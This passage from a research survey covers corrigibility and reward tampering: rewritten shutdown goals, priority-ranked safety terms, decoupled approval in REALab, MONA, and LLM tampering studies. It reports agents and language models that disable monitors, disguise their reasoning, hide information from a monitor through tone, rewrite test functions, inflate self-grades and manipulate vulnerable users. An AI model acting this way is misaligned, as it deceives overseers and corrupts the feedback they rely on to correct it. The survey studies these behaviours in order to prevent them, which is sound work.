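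R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ · I

Here a is the ordinary action, i is the choice to accept or refuse updates, and I is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. Q is the total future reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it performed a, refused updates and kept that goal. The bonus δ can be any positive number. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, but Q already includes future reward.

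Suppose the target is worth 10, the tile requests shutdown half the time, and the detour costs 1. With a bonus of 0.5, the values are:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.5 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

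The original goal favours refusing an update, but the rewritten goal favours taking the direct path and accepting it. The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Like a TI-ignoring agent, this agent acts as if no update will take effect, but it does not need a false forecast to do so, because Q correctly describes what would happen if the agent refused the update. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome, so the agent can learn much of Q from ordinary experience.

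The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The original goal must not value its own survival for its own sake.
- An action must have the same effects in the world whatever goal the agent has. This fails if other people can see the goal and respond to it, though Hudson expects them to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent.
- Every way of blocking updates, other than refusing them, must cost at least a little. If the button were on the direct path and cost nothing to press, the agent would have no reason to leave it alone.
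- The designer must specify which channels may carry updates.

Hudson proves that the rewritten goal then favours the same actions as it would if updates could never take effect. Until the first update request, the agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that has that goal. If updates are certain not to take effect, no other corrigible goal serves the original one better.

An extended version adds a penalty, large enough to outweigh any possible gain, for creating agents that do not accept correction. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition of them for later work.

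The rewriting preserves any other flaws in the original goal. If that goal rewards high ratings, for example, the agent still has a reason to flatter its raters. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent may do serious damage before anyone sends an update, or may disable the channel as a side effect. And whoever controls the channel can redirect the agent to serve private interests.

### Testing the rewritten goal

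The first of Hudson's two grid-world experiments had two shutdown tiles. Each tile triggered 90% of the time and had its own button to disable it. Only one tile was a designated channel, and the agent was supposed to accept shutdown from that tile and disable the other. Hudson trained 64 agents with each method, and the table gives the results when both tiles started out active.

| Training method | Accepted designated shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
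|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Rewritten goal | 89% | 3% |

A rate of 89% is close to the maximum, because the tile sent no request 10% of the time. Forcing agents to accept requests is not enough, because most of the agents that could not refuse disabled the tile instead.

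The comparison with the large reward is less informative. That reward was four times as large as the one for reaching the target, so the best strategy was to keep returning to the tile until it triggered, but the agents never learned to do this. They had all started with 512 demonstration episodes in which the agent refused shutdown, so their behaviour partly reflects how much they had learned by the end of training, not only which behaviour best served their goals.

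In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually sent an update that would make the agent collect only ripe fruit. Standard agents refused these updates, and agents that could not refuse avoided the supervised fruit. Agents with the rewritten goal accepted an update in 95% to 98% of trials, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for updates did nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, accepting an update in 96% of trials, but accepted one in only 74% when fruit was scarce.

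Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming problems each. The problems came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests a program can pass only by cheating, for example by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. A fourth model monitored the reasoning of the first three, which had been told that their code would not run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat.

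In two conditions, the prompt told the models to pass the tests without getting caught, and in one of these they could also disable the monitor. In the third condition they could disable it too, but the prompt gave them a version of the rewritten goal, telling them to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without actually doing so. The averages for the three models were:

| Behaviour | Original goal, no way to disable the monitor | Original goal, able to disable it | Rewritten goal, able to disable it |
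|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Disguised their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

With the original goal, GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time, Kimi-K2.5 did so 87.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused, did so 32.8% of the time. Kimi-K2.5 produced most of the disguised reasoning. None of the disguises worked reliably, and the monitor caught almost every attempt to cheat.

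The models cheated no less under the rewritten goal, which is unsurprising because every prompt told them to cheat. This matches the theory, in which the rewriting changes how an agent responds to oversight but leaves the rest of its goal alone. The models did disable the monitor less often, but the prompt for the rewritten goal explicitly told them not to disable it, which weakens this result as evidence for the method. A condition with the original goal and a plain instruction to leave the monitor on would have shown whether the rewriting had any effect beyond that of the instruction. Hudson expects that training models on the rewritten goal would teach the behaviour more robustly than a prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

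### Ranking correction above the task

Another approach is to give correction so much weight that no task can compete with it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides the agent's objective into five terms, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the agent waits for a human's approval before it acts.
2. Switch access: it does not change the chance that the off switch works.
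3. Truthfulness: it says nothing false.
4. Low impact: it avoids acts that would change how well it could pursue a range of other goals.
5. The task itself.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these terms, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority term cannot outweigh a higher-priority one. For example, the deference term is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. If this term has a weight of 100, acting without approval lowers the sum by 200 points compared with waiting. If the task term ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, it can offset at most 20 of those points.

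Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the partially observable off-switch game, the agent's best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch working and tell the truth, whatever each side knows. In the software patch example, the agent would ask before installing either patch, whereas an agent that maximised the shared payoff would install A without asking. If the agent could not tell the user which patch was waiting, asking first would reduce the expected value from 1.75 to 0.5.

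The guarantee that the agent also benefits the human depends on the human being vigilant, meaning that she switches the agent off whenever the evidence she has indicates that its action would do more harm than good. Nayebi shows that without further assumptions, an agent can be corrigible and still harmful. The truthfulness term does not ensure that the human has the evidence she needs, because the agent can fail to mention the muddied well without saying anything false.

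A second theorem extends the result to tasks with many steps and to agents that learn the five terms imperfectly, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step away relative to an immediate one. W is the sum of the four safety weights plus the most the task can contribute. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, and W is more than 4α₄ because the other three safety weights are larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Increasing all the weights does not help, because it raises both the margins and the threshold they must exceed.

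The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of steps, so the result is much weaker for a long task than for a single decision. With a γ of 0.1, the same error adds 11,111 times as much to the bound over five steps as over one.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program ever stops, and that is known to be impossible. This matters if an attacker replaces the agent's objective with something unknown. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible but cannot rule out a later violation.

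The switch-access term penalises any change in the expected chance that the switch works, including an improvement. If the switch breaks by accident, the agent loses points by repairing it, so it has even less reason to do so than an indifferent agent. Penalising only reductions would remove this disincentive, but the agent would still need a positive reason to make the repair.

The deference term also penalises an agent for switching itself off without being asked. Nayebi takes this penalty from the 2015 requirements of Soares and his co-authors, which forbid an agent to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops that ban. It also argues that the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances, so it specifies the circumstances in which agents should comply with such requests and not try to prevent them. A designer who follows this advice has to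 specify when deference comes first, instead of ranking it above everything else in every situation.

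## What experiments on trained agents and language models show

The theory behind the three remedies describes agents that maximise a stated objective without error, but engineers train neural networks. The experiments on learning systems described so far each tested only part of a remedy. AssistanceZero inferred a player's goal in Minecraft, the path-specific recommender protected the preferences of simulated readers, and Langlois and Everitt let a supervisor change an agent's actions but not its reward function. None tested a complete version of any of the three designs on an agent that could corrupt the feedback it learned from.

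### A room where the agent can reach its own feedback

In an ordinary simulator, the reward reaches the agent through a channel outside the simulated world, so the agent cannot tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel. Its three-dimensional simulation, built at DeepMind, stores all feedback in registers, which are physical objects in the same room as the agent. The main type of register is a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis encodes a number. Pushing the movable block makes the next reading wrong, while shifting the base block makes all later readings wrong.

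The platform uses a true reward, which the agent never sees, only for evaluation. It also records the difference between the number written to a register and the number the agent reads. An agent may knock into a block by accident, so this difference does not show whether tampering was deliberate. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each design with a baseline agent.

In the main task, small apples worth 1 point each lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 points sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that took its reward from a register went straight to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples.

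Kumar and colleagues left it to future work to test cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the counterfactual oracle and Everitt and Hutter's 2019 designs in the same way.

### Decoupled approval

The same group did test a method of its own in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The method changes ordinary training in two ways. First, a supervisor scores how good an action is, including its long-term effects, so the agent can pick the action with the highest score without looking ahead. Second, the agent asks for the score of one action while performing another.

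In the simpler of their two versions, each step of training goes as follows:

1. The policy assigns a probability to every action available in the present state.
2. The agent draws an action from these probabilities and performs it.
3. It draws a second action independently from the same probabilities and asks the supervisor about that one.
4. The supervisor's score comes back through a register, which the performed action may have corrupted.
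5. The learning rule makes the action in the question more or less likely, depending on the score. The performed action gets no credit.

To see why this helps, suppose the agent is equally likely to pick an apple or push the register. The supervisor gives 1 for the apple and 0 for the push, but a push adds 10 to the next score the register shows.

| Action | Average score if the agent asks about the action it performs | Average score if it asks about an independently drawn action |
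|---|---|---|
| Pick an apple | 1 | 6 |
| Push the register | 10 | 5 |

Without decoupling, the agent learns to push. With it, the pushes inflate both averages by 5, and the apple stays ahead by 1.

The proof generalises this. Let k be the action in the question, δ(s, k) its true score in state s, and c the amount the performed action adds. The expected update to the policy is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)]

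where the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to adjust the network to make k more likely. Since the agent draws the two actions independently, the part that contains c equals E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. Only the update from the uncorrupted scores remains.

The argument depends on accurate approval, so the supervisor must be able to foresee where an action leads. It also depends on the corruption adding the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this second assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the feedback about themselves. If a push added 10 only to scores for pushing, pushing would average 5 in the example above and the apple 1, so the agent would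 learn to push. But if the agent pushed in fewer than one step out of ten, pushing would average less than 1 and the apple would score higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

The fool from the worked example also breaks the assumption, because he approves only of rocks. Decoupled approval gives the agent no credit for walking over to him to hear "rock" later. But if the agent happens to be near him when it asks about rocks, it trains on his approval, just as a TI-ignoring agent accepts whatever the fool says when it passes him.

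Decoupled approval is closer to counterfactual reasoning than to the other two remedies. Uesato and colleagues compare it to the counterfactual oracle, which learned only from answers that nobody had read. Both methods break the link between an agent's action and the feedback on that action. Decoupled approval doesn't need a causal model of what would have happened, but the feedback it uses is real and may be corrupt. It also avoids a difficulty of Bayesian reasoning, the need for a neural network that accurately estimates its own uncertainty.

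### Results in REALab

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered with if a register reading was ever off by more than 10. They trained most agents for about 100 million steps.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
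| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison agent had nothing to gain from the registers, so its 6% is probably accidental. The better decoupled agent did no worse.

Most of the improvement came from having agents maximise approval one step at a time. These agents gathered apples and tampered only when their route brought them close to a register. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn against relying on short-sightedness alone, because a single high-level action, such as an instruction to another program, may start a long sequence that ends in tampering.

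The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. But when the researchers trained an agent against it, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one slightly, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Researchers have since seen the same pattern in language models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalties eliminated the cheating that a monitor detected, but the models still learned the cheating it missed.

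These results are weak evidence about human supervisors. A neural network trained with access to the true reward gave the approval, and it answered more questions than any person could. Decoupling also makes each question harder, because the supervisor has to judge an action whose consequences she may never see. The counterfactual agent needed a causal model to make that kind of judgment, which the supervisor now has to make herself.

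### MONA: the overseer does the looking ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applied the short-sighted part of this idea to language models. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which a high reward requires at least two steps. For example, visiting the fool and then collecting a rock earns a reward, but neither step earns anything alone.

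Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with all the rewards that follow it. MONA cuts the later rewards out of the training signal and replaces them with an overseer's forecast:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. She must make this estimate without seeing what happens after the action.

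In the worked example, an overseer who wants diamonds would give an attempt at a diamond 0.25 for that attempt and 0.25 for the next one. She would give a visit to the fool at most 0.25. The rock may still earn a reward of 1 at the next step, but training no longer credits the visit with any of that reward.

A TI-ignoring agent assigns the same values, and MONA resembles corrigibility more than it does the other two remedies. In both, actions are judged by a present standard, so the agent gains nothing by changing later feedback. But a TI-ignoring agent makes its own forecasts and may find a long plan that nobody else understands, whereas a MONA agent learns a long plan only if the overseer can understand why each step is useful.

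Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to control its present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's present approval, but no incentive to control any later state or reward. They acknowledge that the agent can therefore still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer now.

### Three ways to cheat in two steps

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, and gave both methods exactly the same rewards for each step.

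In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward by passing those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to tamper with this standard by writing tests that were correct but trivial, then code that passed them but failed independent tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward from its own tests but did better on the independent ones.

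In the second environment, the model had to get past a monitor that penalised any mention of an applicant's nationality. The model rewrote a loan application without the nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The monitor found almost nothing, and the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

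The third is a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects it falling. An agent can commit input tampering by first blocking the camera with one box, which lets it push both in and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) rechecked the released data and found that ordinary agents did this in 91.5% of cases and MONA agents in none.

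The MONA agents in that comparison had perfect approval. The 2026 paper also reports runs in which a trained model supplied the approval, as one would probably have to in a real system. The best agent in these runs never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and the paper suggests that the agent had not learned enough.

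### What MONA costs

The approval must not depend on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this requirement in the loan task by violating it. They let a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to sway the frozen copy through its tone, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

This requirement limits how the overseer can correct the agent. Suppose she approves of digging with heavy machinery and then finds that it has muddied the well. She can withhold approval next time, but if she lowers the score she already gave, she makes the reward depend on the outcome. The more she does this, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of approval methods between these extremes, and expect methods that depend more on outcomes to achieve higher measured reward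 but be less safe.

An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA probably would not have taught it that move. A designer can let the agent look a few steps ahead. In the camera world, a longer horizon made up for poor approval, but too long a horizon brought the cheating back.

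MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. They intended the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer understand.

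### Language models that tamper

Most reports of cheating by language models describe ordinary reward hacking, which does not alter the measuring process. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and agents built on seven models took them in 57.1% of runs, with individual models ranging from 20.8% to 76.1%. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes such failures to capable models optimising a proxy, and found that reinforcement learning did not correct them. Neither result shows that a model will tamper with the measuring process when it can. To test this, *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) introduced a benchmark that separately records whether an agent alters the program that evaluates it and whether it uses test data it should not have seen.

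*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports feedback tampering in the strict sense. Language models trained on approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

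In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising a news article in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of quality. A third condition had no self-grading.

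In theory, if a top grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r < 1, the top grade earns at least 1 − r more every time. On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with a quality of about 0.20 with external rewards. The effect was much weaker for film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Mistral solved 75% of the arithmetic problems while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper and still do the task.

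The self-grading conditions used the same prompts, so the experiment isolates the effect of linking reward to the grade. Removing that link largely solved the problem for these two models. Africa and Ting doubt that this would be enough for a model that understands its situation better. Such a model might inflate its grades because people will use them to decide whether to deploy it.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied models that rewrite the reward program. They trained two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems and gave them write access to the function that ran the tests, without suggesting that they use it. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned 3 more. Both models went through the same phases in each of five training runs:

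- In the first ten or so steps, they often rewrote the tests but kept real checks in them, which their own code then failed.
- For about the next fifteen steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with lines that only printed text, and this soon became their main strategy.

The models returned to tampering more readily when honest reward was scarce. Given easier problems, the larger model kept solving them and never returned to tampering, though the smaller one did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to training, both models returned to tampering sooner. They point out that a developer could more simply deny the model write access, which they granted only to make the behaviour easy to study.

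Wu and Tang's method follows earlier work, including *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study of reward tampering by Denison and colleagues. They cite that study for the claim that hacking strategies can carry over to new prompts and evaluations. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 study of production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, for the claim that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. This second claim is about what a model learns after it has cheated, which may happen whether or not the cheating involved tampering. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up Anthropic's study outside production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and, going by their title, found "some" of the same effect.

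### Can a language model tell whether its feedback is corrupt?

The Bayesian remedy needs a likelihood that covers both honest and corrupted feedback. A designer might hope to get this likelihood from a language model, since its training text includes a great deal about how people lie and make mistakes. Nik Khah (2026) tested a small part of a model's ability to provide it in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*.

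The model reads the record of a game with two options, one of which pays a point in each round. A source reports the results accurately for four rounds. After that, the payouts may swap, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both may happen. If the reports reverse, either the payouts have swapped or the source is reporting the opposite of each result, and the model cannot tell which from any number of further reports. This is the situation behind the "no free lunch" theorem for corrupted rewards.

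Nik Khah then adds one verified record, which gives the true result of a single round. Under the prompt's rules, a source that starts lying lies in every later round, so the source is honest if its report matches the record and lying if it doesn't. The model can answer only with a single letter, so it cannot reason in writing. Each figure below comes from 64 versions of the game in four wordings.

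| Payouts after round 4 | Source | Qwen2.5-32B correct | Qwen2.5-72B correct | Llama-3.1-70B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Honest | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Swapped | Honest | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| Unchanged | Lying | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Swapped | Lying | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models caught nearly every liar, but they often accused an honest source. Nik Khah had set rules in advance for discarding unreliable results, for example when a model often failed even with the answer in the prompt. On a strict reading, these rules exclude Qwen2.5-72B's result for swapped payouts and both of Llama's results for honest sources. They do not exclude the larger Qwen model's 62% accuracy on honest sources when nothing had changed, which means it called an honest source a liar 38% of the time.

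A designer could allow for a known error rate, but the rate depended on irrelevant details. If a model accuses every liar and 38% of honest sources, an accusation should raise the probability of lying from 50% to 72%, or from 5% to 12%. The larger Qwen model wrongly accused 19% of honest sources when the game was worded like sports commentary, and 62% when the same game was worded like the minutes of a meeting. Assuming again that every liar is accused, an accusation should raise a 50% probability of lying to 84% with the commentary wording and to 62% with the minutes wording. Qwen's accuracy also depended on which round the record covered, and Llama's on which letter stood for "honest".

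All three models did worst when an honest source's reports reversed because something real had changed, though two of those three results are among the excluded ones. A user who corrects an agent resembles that source, so an agent that relied on the models' verdicts would tend to treat a sincere correction as corrupt feedback.

Correctly identifying a liar did not help the models much either. Later in the game, the source reported on two new options, and a separate prompt asked the model which one paid. A model that knows the source is lying should pick the option reported as losing. After correctly identifying a liar, the Qwen models did this only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama did it 37% to 44% of the time.

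Nik Khah accepts that models might do better if they could reason before answering, and the three he tested are well behind the best models of 2026. Even if models scored perfectly, the designer would still have much to do, because the prompt supplied the likelihood by listing the two things that could have gone wrong and explaining how a lying source behaves. A deployed agent would have to work out what forms corruption might take, and someone would have to provide verified records that neither the agent nor a dishonest source could falsify.

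### From the objective to the trained network

A causal influence diagram shows what an objective rewards, but Uesato and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which objective, if any, a learning algorithm optimises. For example, their Q-learning algorithm updates its estimates more often for actions that the agent asks about more often, so it includes a correction that gives rarer questions more weight. Agents tampered in 12% of episodes with the correction and 19% without it, although all of them were supposed to maximise the same feedback.

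They therefore studied the training process directly, as Langlois and Everitt later did, and defined two kinds of incentive. The first concerns the policy the algorithm eventually settles on, and the second concerns the direction in which each update moves the policy on average. They could not prove that training a neural network with policy gradients ends at the best policy.

Even when the objective rewards tampering, a network may not learn it. In *REALab*, an agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator could have made its task easier by fixing the register at a constant value, but did not. In Wu and Tang's experiment, rewriting the tests could have been rewarded from the first step, but the models had to discover a way of doing so that worked. An agent that does not tamper in an early test may therefore simply not have found a way to do it yet.

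Habits from earlier training matter too. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's signal in the loan task, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still avoided mentioning it and kept hiding it in its tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during training. In Africa and Ting's experiment, models that gained nothing from their own grades still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

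The proofs therefore do not rule out tampering by a network whose training gave it no reason to tamper. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides but does not guarantee how the model will behave. If developers have shaped a model's character by other means, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Uesato and colleagues raise a related question about checks that work only during training. If such checks make tampering impossible while the agent learns, the agent gets no feedback on what to do when it later meets an unguarded register, and its behaviour there depends on how the network generalises.

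One response is to examine the model's internal activity. Wu and Tang looked for a pattern that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about doing things properly. Although none of the sentences were about programming, the pattern separated solutions that rewrote the tests from other solutions almost perfectly, with a score of 97 where guessing would give 50. Wu and Tang then reduced the credit for solutions in which the pattern was strong. This suppressed the tampering more robustly than blocking the pattern while the model wrote its answers.

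Training against such a measure rewards the network for evading it, as the agent in REALab learned to evade the tampering detector. Wu and Tang limited this by penalising only solutions with an above-average score, so a model gains nothing by lowering its score below the average. It can still gain by lowering a high score to the average while continuing to rewrite the tests.
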